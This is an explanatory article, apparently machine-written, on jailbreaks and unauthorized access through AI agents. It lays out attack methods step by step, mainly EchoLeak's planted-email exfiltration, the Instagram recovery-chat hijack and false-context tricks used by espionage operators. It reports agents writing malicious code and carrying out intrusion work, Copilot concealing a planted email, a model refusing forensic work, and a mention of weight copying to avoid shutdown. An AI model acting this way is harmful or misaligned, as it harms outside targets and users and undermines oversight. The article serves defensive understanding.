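# Unlocking Forbidden Capabilities and Gaining Unauthorized Access in AI Agent Jailbreaks

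## What are the two kinds of escalation?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read data and take actions as well as write text. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something its training, instructions or surrounding filters should prevent. Attackers use jailbreaks and related tricks on agents for several purposes, two of which are called escalation. The first, capability unlocking, means getting a model to give help that its maker forbids, such as help with a cyberattack. The second, unauthorized access, means reaching systems or data without their owner's permission, as when an attacker chatting with a shop's support agent gains access to the shop's customer records.

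### Vendors, deployers, users and targets

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. At each step, the model takes in the user's request, the record so far and its memory, then produces an action, which is either a tool call or a message to the user. The result goes into the record and the loop repeats. In the paper's running example, a user asks a cooking assistant for a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients. The agent searches a recipe database, asks which dish the user prefers, checks the pantry inventory and orders whatever is missing. Nearly every step involves a system that someone owns, so questions of access come up far more often than with a chatbot that only writes.

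More than one organization is often responsible for an AI agent. The vendor trains or serves the model and writes its usage policy, which sets out what people may use the model for. The deployer builds the model into a product and gives the agent its tools, data and permissions. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) says this division of labor is common, with a few general models supporting a wide range of applications. A weakness in one model can therefore appear in many products, and each product can add its own weaknesses, such as exposing data that only that application holds.

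The user is whoever gives the agent its task, such as a customer or an employee, and can be either the attacker or the victim. The outside target is a person or organization that neither runs nor uses the agent but is attacked with its help.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a typical jailbreak, the attacker is the user. They may present a request as role-play, or write it in a language or format that the model's safety training barely covered. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists both as standard strategies.

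In prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions that the model follows. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as text. NIST likens this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the deployer's. Often it is indirect, meaning that the attacker hides the instructions in a page, email or file that the agent will later read for someone else.

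Outside text can contain legitimate instructions as well as attacks. A cooking agent should follow a recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F, but an inbox-summarizing agent should not follow an email's instruction to send all customer data to a stranger. Siu and colleagues therefore set two conditions for indirect prompt injection: the instruction comes from a source the system has not authenticated, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

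Neither "jailbreak" nor "prompt injection" specifies what the attacker wanted. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review that classifies 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defenses, separates the way in (a user's prompt, a retrieved page, a stored memory, a tool's output) from the aim (getting round a safety policy, stealing data, triggering an unauthorized action). It counts a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets round an explicit safety policy. NIST similarly separates aims. A user who types adversarial text into a system may be trying to enable misuse, extract private information or make an agent run the attacker's database queries.

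Two of NIST's categories roughly match the two kinds of escalation. "Misuse enablement" covers attacks that circumvent an owner's restrictions on the use of an AI system, and "privacy compromise" covers unauthorized access to restricted information. The match is not exact, because NIST counts the theft of a model's own weights as a privacy compromise, and misuse enablement includes restrictions set by a deployer as well as those set by a vendor.

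Other surveys don't separate the two kinds of escalation. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a way past an agent's security checks that lets attackers "access sensitive data or perform unauthorized operations". According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, a successful jailbreak unlocks, for the rest of the session, everything the agent's tools can do, including taking files. But a jailbroken agent can take files only if its deployer gave its tools access to them, so jailbreaking an agent that can read only a shop's opening hours yields no files.

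### Privilege escalation in ordinary software

The word "escalation" comes from older security engineering, where it has a fairly exact meaning. NIST's glossary entry *privilege* defines a privilege as a right that, once granted, lets an entity access an otherwise restricted object or resource. An authority defines these rights in policy or rules. Privilege escalation, then, is gaining rights beyond those given to one's account. OWASP's *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, part of a nonprofit's guide to testing web applications, adds that the application should have prevented the gain, and that the usual cause is a flaw in the application.

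Escalation can be vertical or horizontal. *Access control vulnerabilities and privilege escalation*, a tutorial by PortSwigger, which makes web-testing software, gives an example of each. Vertical escalation means gaining a higher role. For example, an ordinary user finds the address of the administrators' page, opens it, and can now delete other people's accounts. Horizontal escalation means gaining access to what belongs to another user of the same rank. For example, a user changes the identification number in the web address of their account page and sees somebody else's account.

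In both kinds of escalation, the login can work correctly while access control fails. Authentication establishes who the user is, and access control is a separate step that decides whether that user may do what they are trying to do. OWASP suggests a test that any online shop could run. The tester logs in as one customer, changes the order number in the request that fetches an order, and checks whether someone else's order comes back.

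### Usage policies and permissions

A vendor's usage policy governs what the model should help with. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits input to the company's products, including people who use Claude through another company's product. A shopper who chats with a retailer's Claude-based agent is bound by it, possibly without knowing it exists. Among other things, the policy forbids finding or exploiting weaknesses in a system without the owner's authorization, creating malware, and designing weapons. It also forbids jailbreaking without Anthropic's prior authorization.

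A permission is a narrower thing: a right, which the owner of a system or of data grants, to use that particular resource. Siu and colleagues write permissions as a set *R* of pairs. If the pair (user, own calendar) is in *R*, the user may open that calendar. If the pair (user, colleague's calendar) is missing, the user may not. They treat jailbreaks with a different piece of notation, a set *O* of all the objectives that an agent may pursue. In these terms the two kinds of escalation come down to two separate conditions:

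- For capability unlocking, the user's objective *o* lies outside the allowed set: *o* ∉ *O*.
- For unauthorized access, the user has no right to the resource: (user, resource) ∉ *R*.

A request can involve a forbidden capability or unauthorized access without involving both. For example, asking for bioweapon instructions doesn't require access to anyone's database, and asking to read a colleague's calendar without permission has an ordinary objective.

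Siu and colleagues hold that an agent should refuse objectives outside *O* in every context, which is hard to dispute for their own example, weaponizing anthrax. The rule fits cyberattacks less well. Anthropic allows security testing on systems that the tester owns, with the system owner's authorization, or within an authorized bug bounty program, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. People who do this work can also apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards. The same request can therefore be legitimate from one user and a violation from another. The permission that matters here is permission to test a network, not permission to see data in the systems of the business that deployed the agent.

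### One retailer, two requests

Suppose an online retailer runs a support agent on a vendor's model. The agent has two tools. One queries the order database, which holds every customer's name, address and purchases. The other runs short programs, which the retailer allowed so that the agent could calculate refunds and read the spreadsheets that business customers upload.

In request A, a customer wants help breaking into another company. The model would normally refuse, so the customer jailbreaks it. The agent then explains how to break in and writes the code, and it may test some of that code with its own tool.

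In request B, a customer asks for another customer's address. The agent can look it up because its database login covers all orders. If it hands the address over, it has acted as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own wider permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The customer may not need a jailbreak, since asking could be enough if nothing in the system restricts customers to their own orders.

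| | Request A: help breaking into another company | Request B: another customer's address |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule that it breaks | The vendor, in its usage policy | The retailer, in its permissions |
| Whom it harms | The outside target, if the break-in goes ahead | The other customer, and the retailer |
| What the attacker gains | Skill and labor from the model | Data from the retailer's database |
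| Who can fix it | Mainly the vendor, through training, filters and account bans | Mainly the retailer, through checks on each database query |

The rules overlap more than the table shows. Anthropic also forbids gaining access without permission to private information such as non-public contact details, so on a Claude-based agent request B breaks the vendor's policy too. The retailer doesn't want its agent to plan break-ins to other firms' networks either, and may well have written an instruction against it. Removing a rule shows the difference. Without any vendor policy, the customer in request B would still have no right to the other person's address. If the retailer opened its whole database to the public, request A would still be forbidden.

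Breaking some instructions involves neither kind of escalation. A customer who talks the support agent into writing a school essay has gone against the retailer's wishes, and perhaps increased its bill, but the vendor does not forbid help with essays and the agent has not disclosed any protected data.

The harm in request A is easier to assess than in many jailbreaks because the request names its victim. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), on planting vulnerabilities in the code that language models write, contrasts that threat with jailbreaking, where the end user is the adversary and the victim is often unclear. If the customer had asked for general-purpose malware, nobody could yet say who would suffer from it. The victim in request B is a particular person whose address a stranger now has.

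The attackers' gains also differ in kind. How much the customer gains from request A depends on what they could already do. An experienced intruder with good tools may learn little from the agent, while a beginner may learn a great deal. This benefit is usually called capability gain, or uplift. In request B, the customer gets an address they did not have, and the attacker's skill and the model's ability hardly matter.

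The retailer can partly address request A by removing the code tool, which would leave the agent able to give advice and write code but not run it. It cannot retrain the vendor's model. The retailer has more control over request B. PortSwigger advises application builders to deny access by default and to enforce access control through a single mechanism across the whole application. Here that would mean a database query that returns only the logged-in customer's orders, regardless of the model's input. Even a thoroughly jailbroken agent could not then look up the address. The vendor could help somewhat by training its model to be wary of requests for other people's addresses, but it has no list of which customers may see which records.

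Requests like A occur in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations. Vendors also distinguish A from B in their own procedures. When OpenAI (2026) launched a program that rewards reports of safety problems, it directed reports of access beyond a user's authorized permissions to its existing security program and excluded jailbreaks from the new one.

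Request B is close to the textbook case of horizontal privilege escalation, except that it is made through a chat window instead of a web address. Whether request A counts as privilege escalation is disputed, because *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) applies the term to jailbreaking by redefining privilege as the model's willingness to use abilities that it was trained to withhold.

### Agents that overstep with no attacker

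An agent can also exceed its limits when nobody is manipulating it. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant whose user asked for a recipe and its ingredients. The recipe recommends a brand of pan, and the agent browses cookware and adds a skillet to the shopping cart. They call this task drift. They reserve "agentic misalignment" for more serious cases in which an agent pursues a goal of its own, for example by copying its weights to an outside server to prevent a shutdown.

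Data can leak in this way too. In another of their examples, a customer service agent loads one customer's account balance and later mentions it while answering a different customer. The retailer's agent could reveal an address in the same way. The injured customer would be no better off than in request B, and the same check on database queries would prevent the leak. But the person who received the address did nothing to get it, so there is no account to ban and no malicious prompt to find and block. The fault lies in how the vendor trained the model or how the deployer set up the agent. This differs from both kinds of escalation, in which someone manipulates the agent to get what a rule denies them.

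## How does an attacker get forbidden help from an agent, and what does it give them?

In request A, the customer who wants a retailer's support agent to help break into another company faces several safeguards. Anthropic has described its own safeguards in some detail, mostly for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that it released to the public in June 2026. A small group of vetted partners received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

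### The layers of protection

Before any conversation starts, the vendor checks who may open an account and which accounts may use its strongest models. These checks are coarse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that when the US government barred foreign nationals from the model in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July. The checks are even coarser when a deployer sits between the vendor and the users. A retailer that runs a support agent holds the account itself, so the vendor doesn't know who the individual customers are, and banning the account would cut off all of them.

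In refusal training, the vendor trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This produces a strong tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, and unusual wording can weaken that tendency.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model. They check both what the user asks and what the model writes, because a harmless-looking question can have a dangerous answer. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

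Monitoring happens afterwards and can cover many exchanges at once, which helps because fifty requests that each look routine may together look like a break-in. Anthropic retains Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to catch abuse spread over several requests, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigators. About two thirds of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Attackers still have any code they obtained before they were banned.

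### Four categories of cyber request

Security work is hard to police because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to tell apart. In that list, a penetration test is a simulated attack that an organization commissions to find its own weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

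| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, sending stolen data out of a victim's network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving from machine to machine inside a network, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
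| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic puts a capability in the prohibited category if it helps attackers far more than defenders. The company acknowledges that defenders regularly practice evading security software and moving data out of a network, but it blocks both because real attackers do them so often.

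The line between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding depends on what other companies' models can do, so the same request can move from high-risk to low-risk even if Fable 5 doesn't change. If Fable 5 alone can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic wants to block the search. Once several widely available models can find it, blocking Fable 5 mainly hinders the people who would repair the flaw.

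### The safety margin

No classifier separates these categories perfectly, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

As a hypothetical example of the trade-off, suppose 10,000 security-related requests arrive in a day and 10 come from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier might block 7 of those 10 and 50 harmless requests, while with a wide margin it might block all 10 and 1,000 harmless requests. Because attackers are rare, most blocked requests are harmless in both cases.

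The margin also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic calls such tricks minor jailbreaks. It distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behavior, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic judged every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor. In September, it wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of the successor model, Fable 5.1. Critical is the top grade on a severity scale that Anthropic has proposed.

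Safeguards against these attacks can also hinder programmers and defenders. In June Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop one reported bypass. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. SecurityWeek reported early usage data showing that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, without a switch to the weaker model. That figure includes people who never do security work, so it is weak evidence of how often security engineers are affected.

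Models can also refuse to help defenders when they need it. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a "safety penalty", citing a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's main cloud model refused to analyze forensic data from the incident, although Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use.

Vendors can reduce these interruptions by improving the classifiers. Some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session after the September update, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). But Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and its safeguards still triggered more readily than those on Opus 5.

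### Why the model cannot see consent

A penetration tester and an intruder both scan a company's network, look for a flaw, exploit it and try to reach valuable data. This is ordinary paid work if the company agreed to it and a crime otherwise. The agreement is in a contract, but the model has only the text of the conversation and whatever its tools return.

If a hired tester and an intruder type the same words into similar accounts, the model has no basis for treating them differently, so it has to help both or refuse both. More training cannot solve this, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two. That information has to come from outside the conversation, such as from a check on who the user is or proof that they control the system under test. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to refuse both users until the company has better controls of this kind.

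Attackers get forbidden help by giving the agent false context. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs that AI coding tools had left on malicious actors' computers. Claiming to own the equipment was often enough to get help, and other actors presented their work as a security competition or split it into parts that each looked innocent. Talos found no sophisticated tricks. It had these logs because the actors had been careless. The analysis shows that simple lies sometimes work, but it gives no success rates.

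In one case in the logs, an actor asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test protections on a home network. After some questions about the target, the model built it. Later prompts suggested a different purpose, because the actor seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The model objected repeatedly once it had this context, but it had already delivered the basic tool.

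### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Vendors have mostly trained and tested refusals on written answers. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that this training does not reliably carry over to models with tools, memory and autonomy. It based that conclusion partly on an experiment in *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

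In the experiment, seven models received explicit requests for malicious programs, once directly and once through OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that can write files and run commands. Another model judged whether the output was harmful. The table gives the share of requests that produced harmful output.

| Model | Asked directly | As a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 15.0% |
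| o1 | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.3% | 26.3% |
| Mistral Large | 32.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 72.5% |

Saha and colleagues report an average increase of 1.6 times. This figure averages the seven ratios, so models that started from a low rate influence it strongly. The average success rate rose from 31% to 45%, or about 1.4 times.

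The agents' logs suggest a reason for the increase. A model would refuse at first, but the agent software would automatically prompt it to continue. When the model began planning, it often recast the task as an educational demonstration, and it expanded the demonstration into a full program over later steps. GPT-4.1 was the exception partly because it responded with clarifying questions. A real attacker would have answered them, but nobody was there to answer in the automated setup, so the model often wrote nothing.

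The GPT-4.1 agent's harmful output rose from 15% to 49% when the requests described an attack without using words such as "flood attack". Across six models, the average success rate was 74% when agents were given a half-finished malicious project to complete, compared with 58% when they started with an empty workspace. About 31% of the attempts on those half-finished projects produced harmful code that ran without errors. Running without errors in a test container is much easier than working against a defended network, so these rates overstate what an attacker could use.

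Newer experiments have mostly had similar results. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026), four models produced harmful output in 24 of 2,448 attempts using direct chat or two simple variations, but in all 816 attempts using a longer workflow inside a coding agent.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, studied finance, healthcare, education and law instead of coding. They gave five openly available models matched versions of each harmful request, with and without tools, and used fixed rules to detect forbidden actions, such as a transaction without the required approval. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool setting. The 10% figure is weak evidence of safety, because that model, Command R, called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.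 The prompts in the tool setting also named specific tools, so their wording may explain some of the effect.

Gupta and colleagues also measured a signal in the models' internal activity that is associated with refusal, and found it weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented some unsafe tool calls, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all, so the weakened signal explains only part of the problem.

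Running a model inside an agent can make it more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) used an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get the model to comply. GPT-5.5 complied with 2% of the requests on its own and 60% inside either of two chemistry agents. One of those agents, CACTUS, lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 56% to 36%. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 requests, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the agent software matters as well as the model. A vendor that tests refusals only in chat therefore doesn't learn how the model responds inside an agent.

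### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

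The group built its attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary security tools. After a human operator entered a target, the system divided the attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to separate instances of Claude, none of which could see the whole plan. The operators also falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing, claims that a model cannot check.

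Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses and wrote exploits. After breaking in, it collected passwords and other credentials, tested where they worked, and used them to reach other systems. At one technology company, it searched databases and sorted the stolen information by its value as intelligence. It also kept written records so the operators could resume an attack after a break or hand it to colleagues.

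Humans chose the targets and approved the major steps, deciding when to move from scouting to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and speed of requests, which at times reached several per second. In one of the report's two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the total time in these examples was between about 1% and 14%.

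Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group gained speed and labor more than new techniques. It relied mostly on open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers, and focused its own engineering on connecting them to Claude. The group was already well resourced, so the campaign is weak evidence about what a beginner could achieve.

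Refusal training failed once the operators had established their cover story. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organizations and the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Almost everything publicly known about the operation comes from Anthropic, which names no victims. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable and that its monitoring works. Its description of what the operators asked Claude to do is probably accurate, since it had the records. The 80–90% figure is less certain, because Anthropic could not see what the operators did outside Claude.

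### Criminal use in 2026

By 2026 similar methods had reached ordinary criminals. In July, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim. In March Trim posted a jailbreak tutorial, and by June he was marketing a product that combined Claude and another model with 14 conventional scanning tools. He advertised that it could produce a finished report on a target website in under ten minutes. The speed is a seller's claim, but the quick move from tutorial to product shows that buyers may not need to know how to jailbreak a model themselves.

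Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that the operating model of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organizations. An automated process they ran against network equipment produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in one month.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Talos places more emphasis on existing skill. In the logs it examined, beginners made malicious tools that worked but had limited functions, and struggled to improve them, while experts built advanced platforms for breaking into systems. These positions are easier to reconcile because they rest on different evidence. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, which leaves out most beginners who tried and failed, while Talos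 saw whatever careless users had left behind. AI seems to help beginners do considerably more than before while still giving the largest advantage to people who can recognize and correct its mistakes.

None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and the attackers achieved a good deal with older models.

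### Whose systems are breached?

The espionage group used Claude through accounts on Anthropic's service and assembled its own agent, supplying the tools itself, so it did not have to break into Anthropic or a deployer's product. It breached the outside targets through software flaws and stolen credentials. Jailbreaking Claude did not give the group permission or passwords to enter those networks, but it did provide an agent that could search for a way in.

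An outside target has little influence over the agent used against it. The target cannot retrain the model, adjust the classifiers or ban the attacker's account, so it has to defend itself as it would against any other intruder.

Some attackers use other customers' accounts through stolen API keys, the secret codes that many programs use to connect to a model and that identify the paying customer. In the spring of 2026, one politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic says the criminals took the keys from its customers' systems and never compromised its own.

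Stealing a key adds another victim, who may pay for the attacker's usage and come under suspicion for it. The key gives the attacker computing time and helps hide their identity, but to get forbidden help they still have to get past the safeguards that apply to the key's owner.

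## How does an attacker get into a deployer's systems through its agent?

The espionage group of 2025 had to break into each of its targets. The customer who makes request B, asking a retailer's support agent for another shopper's address, only has to get the agent to use its existing login to the order database on their behalf.

### The confused deputy

This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging notes. To let the compiler save the usage statistics it collected, the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file.

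One user told the compiler to write its debugging notes to the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argued that the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. They could not make it reject every file in its home directory, because some users might have legitimate access to files there. If they had used a list of sensitive files, they would have had to update it whenever someone added another. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file.

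The engineers let the compiler "switch hats", so that it could ask to open a file on the user's authority alone, but some programs soon needed to switch between more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize whoever holds them to use it. A user could give the compiler a capability for their own output file but not for the billing file, because they would not have one for that file.

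An AI agent can be in the same position as the compiler. Siu and colleagues give the agent its own entries in their set *R* of permissions. In request B, *R* contains the pair (agent, other customer's record) but not the pair (customer, other customer's record). A database that checks only the agent's entry will return the record.

Agents also make the problem harder in three ways, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). An agent's decisions depend on wording and partly on chance, whereas a compiler follows fixed rules. Authority passes through more parties, including users, deployers, other agents and outside services. The attacker's request can also arrive inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command.

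### One record or a million

Suppose the retailer's database holds a million customer records. The agent's account can read all of them, but each customer is entitled to see only their own. If queries run with the agent's rights instead of the customer's, an attacker who manipulates the agent could read every record rather than just one.

| How the agent queries the database | Records one session can reach | Of these, records the customer has no right to see |
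|---|---|---|
| With its own rights | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| With its own rights, but at most 50 single-record lookups per session | 50 | Up to 50 |
| With the customer's rights | 1 | 0 |

When the agent uses its own access rights, only the model's judgment protects the other 999,999 records. Suppose the model refuses 999 out of every 1,000 improper requests. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63. One success yields a single address if the tool returns one record at a time, but it could yield the whole customer list if the model can write its own database queries.

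The lookup limit reduces the damage from any one session, but an attacker could still copy the whole database in 20,000 sessions. If the agent has only the customer's access rights, even a model that obeys every request can retrieve only one record, so the refusal rate no longer matters for this attack.

To pass on the customer's rights safely, the retailer's server should take the customer's identity from the login and attach it to every query itself. If the model fills in the customer number, an attacker can try to get it to use another customer's.

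Some agents in workplace use have overly broad accounts. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster for the 2026 DEF CON security conference, reports a month-long test of two such agents, one that handled IT and security requests and one that helped developers. Both acted through over-privileged service accounts, which are logins that belong to programs, instead of using the permissions of the employee who was asking.

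### Asking the agent directly

In the simplest attack, the attacker opens a support chat and asks for information about someone else's account, or for a change to it. The model treats this as ordinary support work and calls a tool, the tool runs with the agent's permissions, and the attacker gets the result.

Researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated a version of this in 2025. They used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a replica of a customer-service agent used by the consulting firm McKinsey, then connected it to a test database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the agent disclosed complete customer records. One of the researchers, Sharbat, had sent it instructions in what looked like customer-service emails, and the agent emailed the data back. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s,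 researchers say* quotes him as saying that such agents often have filters on what goes in and what comes out, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". Because the agent was a replica, the demonstration is evidence of a weak design, not of a breach at McKinsey.

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool, without needing a jailbreak. Instagram's owner, Meta, had introduced the tool for people locked out of their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described a video in which pro-Iranian hackers explained the method. The attacker first used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the account owner's hometown. They then requested a password reset, chose to chat with the AI assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address,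 and the attacker used it to set a new password.

Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the AI tool had "functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check that the email address the requester supplied matched the one on the account. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI of blame, but its explanation fits the hackers' description. A more cautious model might have stopped some of the requests, but it would also have locked out some real owners, because people who have lost access to an old email address make much the same request.

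Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people. This is an upper limit, because Meta could not rule out that some of the password resets came from the accounts' owners. The entry dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, 44 days later. The attackers could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, though Meta did not know what they had viewed. They also defaced the Obama White House account and that of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. The attackers said they had taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

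Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, canceled the reset links and required affected users to authenticate again. Some hijackings reportedly continued for a day after the company declared the problem solved, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Meta said it would fix the email check before relaunching the tool, and began reviewing account recovery across its other services.

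Limiting the agent to the user's rights would not have been enough here, because a recovery tool serves people who can't log in and so have no established rights. The tool therefore needs a condition in ordinary code, such as sending reset links only to an address already on file. Two-factor authentication, which requires a code or device in addition to the password at login, kept the attackers out of accounts that had it.

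### Planting instructions for someone else's agent

An attacker who can't talk to an agent may still be able to put text where the agent will read it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains a payment request from the attacker. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The finance agent then calls a payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm that the credential is genuine, but it can't trace the request to a stranger's email.

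In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that they could steal data this way from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats to answer questions. They named the attack EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explained how it worked:

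1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions that appear to be for the employee. It never mentions AI, so Microsoft's prompt injection classifier does not flag it.
2. The email repeats the instructions under headings such as employee onboarding and leave of absence. This makes Copilot more likely to retrieve it when the employee asks about any of those subjects.
3. When the employee asks such a question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions. It finds the most sensitive information in the material it has in front of it and writes that information into the web address of an image.
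4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker.

Microsoft had two protections against the final step. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request. The employee did not have to click anything. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it "for compliance reasons", so Copilot's answer did not cite it.

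The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages in the conversation and any internal files Copilot had retrieved. Ravia wrote that no administrator setting could have prevented it and that Microsoft had confirmed no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim Labs disclosed the flaw privately in January and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The public announcement followed on June 11.

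Copilot could read only what the employee using it could read. The attacker had no access rights in the company, but used the employee's access through Copilot. At the retailer, a planted instruction could expose one record in an ordinary customer's session, or 10,000 in the session of a support worker who is allowed to see that many. Preventing this requires limiting where the data can go as well as who can read it.

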